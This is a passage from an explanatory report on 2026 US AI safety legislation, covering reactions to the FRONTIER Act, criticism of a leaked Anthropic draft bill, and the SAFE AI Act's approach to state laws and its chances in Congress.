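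The same groups do not all agree about the July bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to Capitol Releases, though he wanted some flaws fixed. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI objected that the bill overrides state laws and lacks protection for whistleblowers.

Anthropic lost some of its usual allies in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company had promised to revise the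 draft.

In July the leading bill would have overridden state laws, but by December none of the three main proposals would override stronger ones. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards. That may win some conservative votes, but it will probably lose the bill support among companies that wanted a national law mainly to replace the state ones. Democrats will control Congress from January, but they will need either enough Republican votes to override a veto or the signature of a president whose order disclaimed mandatory licensing.
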